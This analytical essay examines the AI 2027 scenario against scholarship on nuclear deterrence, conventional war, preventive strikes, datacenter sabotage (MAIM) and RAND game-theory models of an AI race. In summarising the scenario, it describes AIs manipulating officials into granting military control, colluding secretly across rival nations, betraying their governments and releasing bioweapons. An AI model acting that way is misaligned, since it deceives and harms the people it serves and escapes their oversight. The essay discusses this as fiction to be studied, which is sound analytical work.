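*AI 2027* returns to nuclear weapons several times after August 2027 but doesn't say whether a first strike would work. In November, China's General Secretary concludes that sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States "easily cause regime change in China". Fearon's argument implies that he is wrong, at least if he means regime change through invasion or threats. The story doesn't say whether Agent-5's 2028 warning of a Chinese first strike is true, but the warning frightens American commanders into giving Agent-5 more control over the armed forces. Both countries build interceptors and new missiles that are harder to intercept, the cycle of move and countermove that Fearon and Winter-Levy would predict.

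The race ending doesn't depend on deterrence failing. Agent-5 gains power because officials find it useful and pleasant to talk to, and within months it advises most of the senior people in the American government. Kokotajlo and his colleagues deliberately avoid anything like the mind control that Fearon treats as an exception. Agent-5 uses ordinary lobbying and office politics, and they think the story would still be plausible if it were only as good at these as a typical corporate lobbyist. The American and Chinese AIs make their bargain to avoid having to fight each other, so the prospect of a destructive war still deters them.

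By the time Consensus-1 releases its biological weapons in 2030, a second strike would have no obvious target, because the attacker is a system that both governments have installed throughout their own countries. Retaliation deters a government that the victim can identify and that has cities to lose. This ending could still happen even if Fearon is right about submarines and missile defense, since his argument counts only against the leaders' reasons for racing.

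Deterrence matters more in the slowdown ending. In Fearon's auction, the President's choice of total victory is a bad bet. The Chinese should be willing to run the greater risk because their leaders stand to lose their government, while the Americans stand to lose only a chance at dominance. But China's own AI betrays its leaders before they can take that risk, so the scenario doesn't address what China's submarines would have done.

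## Short of nuclear war, how much would a lead in AI win?

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and those that do wouldn't risk a nuclear war over every island or border province. A lead in AI could therefore still win a great deal in conventional war, even if Fearon is right that no country could use that lead to conquer a nuclear rival. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that it would win less than people expect. He doesn't claim to know whether AGI is coming soon. He thinks it could help an army make better and faster decisions, but that war limits both advantages.

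### Better decisions

A commander who faces a capable enemy has to gamble, however clever the commander is. Weisiger's main example is the fall of France in 1940. Germany led the French and British to expect its main attack in the Low Countries, then sent its tanks through the Ardennes forest farther south. If the Allied generals had understood this sooner, they could have turned their forces toward the Ardennes and surrounded the German army. An AGI might have chosen the same plan as the best available, but it couldn't have eliminated that risk.

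A defender can limit a smarter attacker's advantage by choosing at random. In a simple game, an attacker can advance by a northern or a southern route, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. The attacker wins by choosing the unguarded route. If the defender guards the north with probability *p*, the attacker wins with probability 1 − *p* by going north and *p* by going south. An attacker who knows *p* takes the route with the better odds, so a defender who guards the north 60 percent of the time loses 60 percent of the time. A defender who tosses a fair coin loses only half the time, and even an attacker who reasons perfectly can't win more often. Fearon gives a similar example in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, and points out that AI couldn't foresee a general's private coin toss because it would lack the detailed physical information needed to predict it.

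The coin protects the defender only until his troops move. If satellites or intercepted messages let the attacker's AI identify the guarded route 80 percent of the time, the attacker wins 80 percent of the time, and with perfect observation he always wins. Real forces also have habits. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, quotes Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, who warns that enemies could use AI to find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations".

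War is also much more complicated than this game. The attacker's AI might find a third route that the defender doesn't know about, which would make the coin toss useless. Or failure might do the attacker so little harm that he can keep trying. Even if the defender tosses the coin again each time, the attacker has a 97 percent chance of getting through at least once in five attempts. Real defenders also have to work out how often to use each of their options, which is easy with two routes and very hard with thousands. Poker players also hide information and bluff unpredictably, yet computer programs have beaten top professionals since 2017.

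Pruet and colleagues describe a related danger. Some moves look attractive but turn out badly only many steps later, as can happen when an army reorganizes its supply lines. A side that plans further ahead than its enemy can set traps like this that the enemy can't avoid.

Weisiger is right that intelligence can't guarantee victory in a single battle, but an AI might win far more often than a human general over a whole campaign. He is also cautious because today's AI still makes surprising elementary mistakes, which a determined enemy would look for. That reason weakens as AI becomes more reliable, but the coin toss works against any opponent.

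### Faster decisions

An army directed by AGI might react before human commanders understood what was happening. Weisiger replies that armies already face so much firepower that they have to spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. By thinking faster, AGI might find the way through such a defense with the fewest losses, but they would still be heavy. Each side also makes the source of its enemy's advantage its main target, so the army with AGI would keep losing its best equipment and could fight only as fast as its factories could replace it.

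Weisiger points to Ukraine, where each side answers new drones with jamming, nets and drones of its own. Since he wrote, the air war there has gone through another full cycle, which *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) tracked week by week. Russia began the year by expanding its drone factories, and in one week in May it launched 2,500 drones. Ukraine responded with large numbers of interceptor drones, which had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May, and the Russian attacks declined. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, which are faster and harder to stop. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July.

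In September, Ukraine intercepted about 55 percent of the 2,730 jet-powered drones that Russia launched. By early December it was intercepting at least 80 percent, according to its commander-in-chief (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). If Russia launched as many drones as in September, that improvement would cut the number getting through from about 1,230 to about 550. The improvement came roughly five months after Russia began using the new drones in large numbers.

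The recovery is incomplete. The commander-in-chief also said Ukraine was short of air-to-air missiles for its fighter jets, the resupply problem Weisiger describes. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) adds that restrictions on American satellite services exposed how much Ukraine relies on American technology. Defenses against ballistic missiles haven't caught up at all. *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts Ukraine's interception rate for these missiles at only 10.2 percent in 2026, far lower than at the beginning of the war.

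The Institute for the Study of War judged in 2026 that Ukraine had regained an overall advantage over Russia in drones. Yet neither army could make the large movements that turn a local success into a major advance, and the institute expected this advantage to last only until Russian innovation caught up.

Russia and Ukraine innovate at roughly the same speed, though, and a large lead in AI might end that balance. A five-month delay is tolerable against an enemy that also needs months to produce something new. But a country that could field a new weapon every month would be several weapons ahead by the time its enemy had countered the first.

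### Would AI help the attacker or the defender?

Fearon guesses that AGI would favor the defender in conventional war once more than one country had it. Better sensors and more accurate weapons would help both sides, but attackers have to cross ground to take territory, which exposes them. Defenders could also use more sophisticated, remotely controlled mines.

Fearon allows for several exceptions. The first country to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize disputed territory that nobody would fight a nuclear war over. Azerbaijan's early use of drones similarly helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon does not consider such gains new in the history of military technology.

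A surprise attack on Taiwan could have larger consequences. Chinese missiles already threaten American forces in the western Pacific, and better targeting might let China disable many of those forces at the start of a war. The United States could protect its forces by hiding and moving them, much as nuclear powers protect their missiles, but it would need time before the attack.

The other exception is cyberspace. If both sides could break into each other's military networks, commanders would trust their own systems less, and Fearon thinks this might make them slightly more reluctant to start wars. But if one side could disable the enemy's communications and sensors while finding every intruder in its own networks, it would have a large advantage, at least for a while. Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic. Weisiger also considers cyberspace the most likely place for AGI to outperform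 people by a wide margin, but he notes that Russia has had every reason to use its whole cyber arsenal against Ukraine and still hasn't disabled Ukrainian society.

These exceptions cover much of the plot of *AI 2027*, in which one country is ahead, its hackers attack the other, and both move forces around Taiwan. Fearon's general guess, which assumes that both sides have AGI, is therefore weak evidence against the scenario.

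### From victory to control

Winning on the battlefield may not give a country what it went to war for. The United States easily defeated the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't install the kind of government it wanted in either country, and Weisiger argues that a lack of military power wasn't the reason. He doubts that AI-written propaganda would have helped. People who suspect a message comes from an enemy's AI might resist an occupation more stubbornly.

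The comparison is imperfect. American voters tired of both wars partly because soldiers were dying, and an occupier with robot soldiers and constant surveillance might stay much longer. A country may also have goals that don't require governing anyone, such as sinking a fleet or destroying a datacenter. But the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on political control being easy, since the Communist Party falls without the nationalist resistance that Weisiger would expect.

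Jacob Stokes, who wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS, applies similar reasoning to the whole rivalry between the United States and China. He describes five ways in which AGI could shift power between them:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- loss of control over the AI itself
- the political effects that follow from all this

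Only one of the five is military, and losing control of AGI could leave the country that built it weaker than before. The others bring power only if a government can find cost-effective uses for AGI.

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, likewise told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact will depend mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. He compared a military that can't absorb it to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

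### War at machine speed

Some military writers expect far more from a lead. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that AI alone will run the decisive opening battles of future wars, and that any country that insists on keeping humans involved will lose. He imagines thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones. Some of the first few million drones would be sent to get shot down while reporting what hit them, and the next few million would attack the targets they revealed. No human could follow the fighting, so commanders would give the AI its instructions beforehand, probably in tens of thousands of pages. The AI would reprogram itself as it fought, and Lacey thinks it might be ten times better at fighting by the end of the first day.

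He supports this with the American campaign against Iran in 2026. According to Lacey, a system called Smart Maven made targeting five times faster, and Anthropic's model Claude then made it another ten times faster. This allowed more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days. But Iran is much weaker than the United States. Weisiger agrees that AI will widen the gap between advanced armies and those unprepared for modern war, but he doubts that it will do the same between great powers.

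Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, sees "hyperwar" emerging in Ukraine, where AI and autonomous weapons bring decisions to machine speed. But neither army has yet been able to turn this speed into a major breakthrough. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, goes further than Lacey and argues that conventional strategic ideas can't contain or manage AGI at all. He may be right, but his claim can't be used to estimate how much a lead would be worth.

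Lacey also concedes that the losing side might refuse to accept defeat, that both sides might run out of drones and missiles before either had won, and that AI might fail in situations unlike its training data. Soldiers would then have to take and hold the ground. Lacey and Weisiger agree about much of what a long war would involve, but disagree about whether the opening of a war could be one-sided enough to keep it short.

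### A million robots a month

The race ending of AI 2027 deals with the problem of resupply by making production much faster. By the end of 2028, its special economic zones produce a million robots a month. The conversion of factories follows the example of the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making planes and tanks. Superintelligent AI plans and directs the work, telling workers what to do through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. The robots help to build better factories, and most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity.

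Kokotajlo and his colleagues think that such an economy could double in about a year even if it had to supply itself, and faster if it could trade with the ordinary economy. One of their reasons is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is weak evidence, because a factory's machines are harder to make than cars and the factory buys many of its parts from other companies.

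Even if the team is right about growth, a short lead would produce only a small advantage in numbers unless robot economies double very quickly. If two countries' robot economies follow the same path and double every *T* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's economy 2^(*L*/*T*) times as large. In the story, DeepCent is three months behind in November 2027. If the robot economy doubles every year, that lead gives the United States only 19 percent more robots. China would also start with more factories, which this calculation ignores. If the robot economy doubled every month, the same lead would give the United States eight times as many robots. The team thinks doubling times of a few weeks may be possible eventually.

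The leader's weapons might also be much better. In AI 2027, Agent-5's many copies experience the first half of 2028 as a century, so a three-month lead equals 50 years of thinking. If AI could turn its ideas into working weapons just as quickly, that lead might decide a war. But Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production methods and trained units, and that each of these involves thousands of decisions by people who want different things. He thinks the largest military gains may go to the country that first uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, which he regards as mostly a political and organizational problem.

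The two camps disagree mainly about how much AI can speed up building, testing and training. People who expect a short lead to be decisive think AI can speed up these steps almost as much as it speeds up research. The critics think they will still take months or years, which gives the other side time to respond.

### Do the defenders stand still?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI "godlike" powers while everybody else's defenses stay roughly the same. He was writing about an AI that attacks humanity, but the same objection applies to a country that attacks its rivals. If the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors. By his estimate, cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of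 4, immediate testing by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. He thinks the combined factor of 18 would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. Even imperfect defenses might deter an attack, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk a partial failure.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that a friendly rival AI could block any particular method of attack, and that real events would probably be messier than the scenario. But he expects so few companies to control advanced AI by then that nobody independent could build the defenses. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had an AI that people could trust. He thinks defenders six months behind would probably lose, and that protecting computer networks wouldn't be enough. France, for example,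 would also have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies.

Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, answered that a six-month delay seemed survivable, since the attacker and the defenders would both need years to build up their forces. If robot economies double every year, defenders who start six months late with equal resources would have about 70 percent as many robots as the attacker. However, in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs are secretly working together, and they run nearly all the factories.

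## Would a country that is falling behind attack, and would the fight stay limited?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China's General Secretary believes that American AI could soon bring down his government. He offers concessions in exchange for a pause, but the US President turns him down in November 2027. The General Secretary then makes no threats and gives his military no orders, although he has hundreds of nuclear weapons and his missiles can reach Taiwan's chip factories.

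He might well hold back, but the scenario needs to explain why, because scholars of war consider governments in his position especially likely to attack.

### Why a declining power might fight

War is so destructive that two governments should usually both prefer a settlement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is that a country whose power is growing quickly can't make believable promises about the future. It can promise to treat its rival generously, but nothing will stop it from breaking that promise once it is strong enough. The weakening country therefore compares fighting now, on fairly even terms, with a future at its rival's mercy. The larger, faster and more permanent the shift in power it expects, the more attractive fighting now becomes.

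Few changes could be larger or faster than the arrival of superintelligence in one country. The General Secretary proposes the obvious remedy of preventing the change. Once the Americans refuse, he faces the problem Fearon described and has no peaceful way to solve it.

Declining powers don't always fight, though. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900. Soviet leaders gave up their empire and then their own state between 1989 and 1991, despite having tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. But few of them expected the Americans to use the opportunity to overthrow them, which is what the scenario's General Secretary fears.

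### When would an attack be worth the risk?

A rough calculation shows how a leader in his position might reason. An attack looks worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *D* > *n* × *N*

where *p* is the chance that the rival will gain dominance, *q* is the chance that an attack will prevent it, *D* is the harm of being dominated, *n* is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and *N* is the harm of nuclear war.

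Suppose the lagging country's leader rates the harm of nuclear war at 100 and of American dominance at 50, and thinks an attack has an even chance of preventing that dominance. If he sees a 10 percent chance of American dominance, attacking would avert an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.5 × 50, or 2.5. He should attack only if he puts the risk of nuclear war below 2.5 percent. If he sees a 60 percent chance of American dominance, the limit rises to 15 percent. At that same 60 percent, a leader who thought American dominance as bad as nuclear war would accept a risk of up to 30 percent.

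These numbers are only illustrations, and the formula leaves out a lot. It compares attacking with doing nothing, but a leader could also negotiate, spy or try to catch up. It omits the other harms of an attack, such as a long conventional war and the loss of foreign trade. Waiting may also carry a risk of nuclear war, so *n* should be the extra risk that the attack creates. Most attacks would delay a rival's program without ending it, and a failed one might make the rival work faster.

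The formula also leaves out the danger that the rival will lose control of its AI. The General Secretary fears this too, which gives him another reason to attack.

### What could China hit?

The best defense of the scenario is that an attack probably wouldn't work. In August 2027 of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI computing, other American companies have another 50 percent, and China has 10 percent. If China destroyed every OpenBrain datacenter, the other American companies would still have five times as much computing as China. They would need only a copy of OpenBrain's model, which is easy to make. The Chinese spies who steal Agent-2 get the whole 3-terabyte (approximately) file out of the building in under two hours.

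Taiwan is an easier target, but attacking it would slow OpenBrain too late to help China. Taiwanese factories make more than 80 percent of American AI chips, so a blockade or invasion would cut off most new ones. The chips already in American datacenters would keep running. By September, OpenBrain's AIs are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and a shortage that starts to slow OpenBrain after six months is little use to a government that expects to lose sooner. An attack would also hurt China's own AI program, which uses smuggled Taiwanese chips.

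In the calculation above, the risk of nuclear war a leader would accept depends on when he considers attacking. Party members first discuss a blockade or invasion in mid-2026, when the Americans still need many more chips. An attack might then have an even chance of stopping them, but a leader who saw only a 10 percent chance of American dominance would accept no more than a 2.5 percent risk of nuclear war. By November 2027 he might see a 60 percent chance of dominance, but an attack on Taiwan might have only a 5 percent chance of preventing it. His limit would then be 1.5 percent, lower than the year before. He isn't frightened enough in 2026 to order an attack that could work, and by late 2027 it would probably be too late for one to succeed.

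That explanation depends on AI improving as fast as Kokotajlo's team supposes. If progress were five times slower, which they think possible, a chip shortage would hurt OpenBrain well before it reached superintelligence, and China's leaders would be both frightened and able to act for years. A slower scenario might therefore be more violent.

The secret bargain between the two countries' AIs is a simpler explanation from early 2028 onward, but it comes too late to account for the General Secretary's restraint in the last weeks of 2027.

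### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who studies deterrence, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that the AI race can cause a war only if it gives a leader a motive to attack and deterrence fails. Most writers focus on the motive, so he focuses on deterrence. He concludes that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than how close it is or what it can do.

The calculation uses the leader's own estimate of *p*, even if it is wrong. Fearon may be right that the United States couldn't use AI to conquer China, but that can't explain the General Secretary's restraint in *AI 2027*, because he believes it could.

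Mueller suggests that real Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy it, and then put it to better use. An attack would destroy the research they hoped to steal. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In another chapter of the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the gap between the great powers to be too short and too uncertain for either to exploit. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. If no single achievement decides that competition, no country has to stop a rival from getting there first. Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks that people in the AI industry exaggerate how much military AI will affect deterrence.

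Most of these arguments for restraint assume gradual change. Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks countries will need more than a few years to absorb it. People who expect superintelligence within a year of AGI have less reason to be reassured by them.

Mueller advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate the military value of AGI. He admits that the American government would find this hard, because AI companies shape opinion on the subject much more than officials do, and they attract investors by promising dramatic results.

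### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller sorts the ways of averting a preventive attack into three groups, which correspond to the main ideas of deterrence theory.

Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A government can defend its datacenters, hide them, harden them or build spares. It has to pay for this in advance, and the precautions may slow its own AI research. The attacker can also look for whatever remains unprotected. If an attack costs almost nothing, as some cyberattacks do, even very poor odds may not deter an attacker. Denial can also include destroying the weapons a rival would use, which would itself be a preventive attack.

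Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate. A threat to do the same damage in return may not be enough, because a country losing the AI race would gladly give up its own program to destroy the leader's. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen. The victim would have to threaten something worse, and the attacker might not believe the threat. Nuclear weapons probably discourage a large missile attack on American datacenters, but nobody expects a nuclear reply to a corrupted training run. If the attacker thinks nobody will find out who was responsible, threats may have no effect.

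Reassurance means making a country less afraid of what will happen if it doesn't attack. Mueller uses Japan in 1941 as an example of a country that wasn't reassured. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and Japanese leaders chose a war they had little hope of winning over what they saw as certain decline. Cutting off AI chips could have a similar effect. In *AI 2027*, the American government tightens its restrictions on exporting them just as China realizes how far behind it is. Mueller suggests several possible reassurances, including joint research, openness about what each side is building, and even deliberately leaving American datacenters open to attack. He warns that reputations change slowly and that governments break promises, so the benefits should continue only while both sides behave well.

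A government can't fully pursue all three. Hardened datacenters strengthen denial but remove the vulnerability that might reassure a rival. In a later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favor resilience. They want the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and they say their strategy isn't a plan for winning the race.

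### Attacks on nuclear programs

Governments have faced a similar choice when rivals were building nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program, a precedent that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. John F. Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1963 and found him uninterested. In September 1964, Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one the following month. The United States has coexisted with a nuclear-armed China ever since, without the worst consequences that some officials feared.

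Israel chose to attack in 1981, destroying Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single air raid. The fight stayed limited, partly because Iraq was already at war with Iran. But Saddam Hussein then greatly expanded his nuclear weapons program and shifted it to secret uranium enrichment. Inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 war.

Governments have also used assassination, computer sabotage and air strikes against nuclear programs in Syria and Iran. None of the countries they bombed had nuclear weapons. China and the United States both do, which makes a direct attack by either much less likely than Osirak might suggest. Past attacks also give little reason to expect that a single strike would achieve much. Israel could confirm from photographs that it had destroyed the reactor, but an attacker that destroyed a datacenter wouldn't know whether a copy of the model was already running somewhere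 else.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. The argument is that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and since each government would know this, none would openly try to dominate. The paper says this situation already largely exists, because datacenters are easy to find and hard to protect.

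The possible attacks run from mild to severe:

- spying on the rival's project
- covert sabotage, such as hackers or insiders quietly spoiling a training run
- open cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling systems or nearby power plants
- missiles or bombs aimed at the datacenters
- wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that cyberattacks would usually be enough to stop a rival's project. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to tell each other which steps they would take and in what order, build datacenters far from cities, and let rivals inspect them, perhaps with AI systems that check for violations without revealing secrets. They advise against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because rivals would sabotage such an obvious bid for supremacy.

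Several decisions in *AI 2027* look reckless by these standards. China puts more than half of its AI computing beside the world's largest nuclear power plant, where a stray missile could release radiation. It also cuts the site off from outside networks, which defeats the American cyberattacks and leaves bombing as the more obvious way to stop the work. In the slowdown ending, the President gathers half the world's AI computing into one company, the kind of project that Hendrycks and colleagues think would invite an attack.

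The idea of bombing datacenters is older than MAIM. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned of extinction from AI. Its paper *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that in 2023 MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed an international treaty banning advanced AI. He wanted the countries that signed it to be willing to enforce the ban by destroying a rogue datacenter with an airstrike. MAIM, unlike his proposal, could begin without a treaty.

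### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that a country would lose about as much by obeying the threat as by defying it. It would end up without superintelligence whether it stopped or its rival sabotaged the project, so it might as well carry on in case the sabotage failed.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend time and money protecting its project, which would slow it down. If it ignored repeated warnings and kept hardening its datacenters, other states would know that its intentions were hostile and could consider "sober next steps". But if the fear of sabotage isn't enough, the real deterrent is whatever comes after sabotage, presumably war, and MAIM is no safer than older kinds of deterrence.

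Analysts also disagree about when a government should attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done by AI with no human help. David Abecassis, another critic of the plan, argues that this stage might last only days or weeks, too short for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years. They add that the line needn't be exact. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

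*AI 2027* gives some support to both sides. In June 2027, OpenBrain's AI makes research on algorithms go ten times faster than it would without AI, and superintelligence arrives in December. Six months is long enough to launch an attack that the armed forces have already prepared. But in June the research would go only half as fast without the company's human researchers, so the AI's work isn't yet fully autonomous and OpenBrain hasn't crossed the line. A Chinese government that waited for a clear violation would lose much of its time to act.

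Critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and his colleague Oscar Delaney question whether retaliation would be reliable and whether the victim could tell who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the objections about retaliation and attribution treat MAIM as if it worked like nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to hit back after an attack, while a state practicing MAIM would disable a dangerous project without having been attacked first. The risk of such sabotage may discourage a rival even if nobody ever identifies the saboteur. They also argue that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters too large and hot to bury easily, and that a powerful state could cut off the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

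That argument is persuasive for a single huge datacenter, but less so for the American AI industry as a whole. Mueller points out that the industry is so large, and has so many spare parts, that it would be difficult to leave vulnerable even on purpose. If each attack only causes a delay, the attacker also has to keep attacking. Suppose each attack sets the rival back six months and has a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. Five years of delay would take ten attacks, and the overall chance of nuclear war would be about 18 percent, which is more than the frightened leader in the earlier calculation would accept.

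The RAND critics worry most about escalation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* takes up their earlier warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so nervously that it attacks by mistake. It adds that the first country to reach superintelligence might be able to block any attack on it. That possibility would give each country a reason to hurry in secret, which is the opposite of what MAIM is supposed to achieve.

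Hendrycks and Khoja think these complaints are really about the race to superintelligence. They argue that states will be tempted to attack each other's projects whether or not the practice has a name, so it is better to agree on rules. They also reject RAND's description of sabotage as coercive, because they see the attempt to gain total dominance as aggression and stopping it as self-defense.

They are right that writing down a series of escalating threats doesn't create the temptation to carry them out. But their argument depends on the victim accepting that it was the aggressor, which an American president whose datacenters were burning is unlikely to do. The plan also needs each side to know what the other is building, and political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, thinks this is harder than its supporters admit.

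Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison of MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program has become less reassuring since they made it in September 2025. That June, the United States had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, Iran had fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire had followed within days. It looked like a good example of a limited fight. But in 2026 the United States carried out the much larger campaign against Iran that Lacey describes.

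### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when this is true.

In their model, two countries each choose to develop AGI cautiously or to accelerate. Exactly one gets there first and receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost, *c*, on both, because a hastily built AGI endangers everyone. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

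(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating alone. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 30 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. The gain is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. This is what one country can expect to receive when the shared danger costs 10 and when it costs 30:

| Its choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
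|---|---|---|
| Cautious, danger costs 10 | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerate, danger costs 10 | 66 | 50 |
| Cautious, danger costs 30 | 60 | 14 |
| Accelerate, danger costs 30 | 46 | 30 |

When the harm from the danger is set at 10, a country always does better to accelerate. When it is set at 30, a country does best to match its rival, whether the rival is cautious or accelerates. Game theorists call this second case a coordination game. Both countries prefer mutual caution, and neither has a reason to abandon it as long as each is confident that the other will be cautious too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* similarly argues that if neither side in a nuclear conflict can escape retaliation, both do best not to attack, so mutual restraint is stable as long as each side trusts the other to see this.

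The RAND model assumes that both countries see the same benefits and dangers, but in *AI 2027* they don't. By November 2027 the General Secretary fears misaligned AI enough to be in the model's coordination game. The President is less afraid and accelerates, so the General Secretary's best reply is to accelerate too. This explains why he keeps funding a technology that frightens him.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning some ordinary profit each round. Cooperation is easier when AGI seems distant, which suggests that a treaty is easiest to keep when it seems least urgent. In the example above, where the danger is a loss of 10, suppose that mutual caution earns a country 2 more per round than accelerating alone would. If each country commits itself to one policy until AGI arrives, mutual caution holds only while the chance of AGI arriving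 in any given round is below 25 percent.

A country in this model can race or be careful, but it can't attack. Philip Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, adds sabotage. He finds that both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. The prospect of wonder weapons and preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Repeating the game also makes it worse, though in the earlier report repetition could help. Root finds conditions in which the countries might cooperate only when he adds dangers that build up and threaten both, such as misuse or loss of control.

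Both RAND papers therefore give a reason to think that fear of AI itself could restrain the two governments, as long as both feel it. The result depends on how much danger the governments will see, which neither paper can establish.

### The missing rungs

Herman Kahn, an early RAND nuclear strategist, made the escalation ladder famous. In *On Escalation* (1965), he described 44 rungs, from a crisis in name only to an all-out nuclear "spasm war". He put the threshold of nuclear use between the twentieth and twenty-first, so leaders had many ways to hurt and frighten each other before they reached it. He said a country can escalate by fighting harder, by fighting over a wider area, or by starting a conflict elsewhere, as China would if it blockaded Taiwan in response to AI research in California.

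Kahn mostly wrote as if leaders chose each rung of the escalation ladder, while Schelling was more interested in what leaders can't control. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described a "threat that leaves something to chance". No sane leader would deliberately start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, but a leader can do something that makes an unwanted war more likely and wait for the other side to back down. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope on which people may slip, and are more likely to slip the farther down they go. He also thought that limited wars stay limited because both sides stop at conspicuous lines, such as a river, a border or the first use of nuclear weapons, which they can recognize without discussing them.

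The race ending of *AI 2027* uses only a few of the lower rungs:

| Step | What happens in the race ending | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and cyberattacks | China steals Agent-2, and American sabotage does little damage | Any Chinese retaliation for the sabotage |
| Show of force | Both countries move forces around Taiwan | Close encounters, accidents and an eventual withdrawal |
| Alert | Nothing | Higher readiness for missiles, bombers and submarines |
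| Ultimatum | Nothing | A demand with a deadline |
| Blockade or invasion of Taiwan | Chinese officials discuss both | A decision, and an American response |
| Strike on datacenters | The Pentagon draws up a plan | A warning to China that the plan exists |
| Way out | China offers concessions for a pause | A smaller bargain after the Americans refuse |

Governments use military alerts to send messages. In October 1973 the United States raised the readiness of its forces worldwide to discourage the Soviet Union from sending troops to the Middle East. An alert is also dangerous, since the other side may take it for preparation to attack. *AI 2027* describes forces moving around Taiwan but does not show anyone trying to work out what the movements mean.

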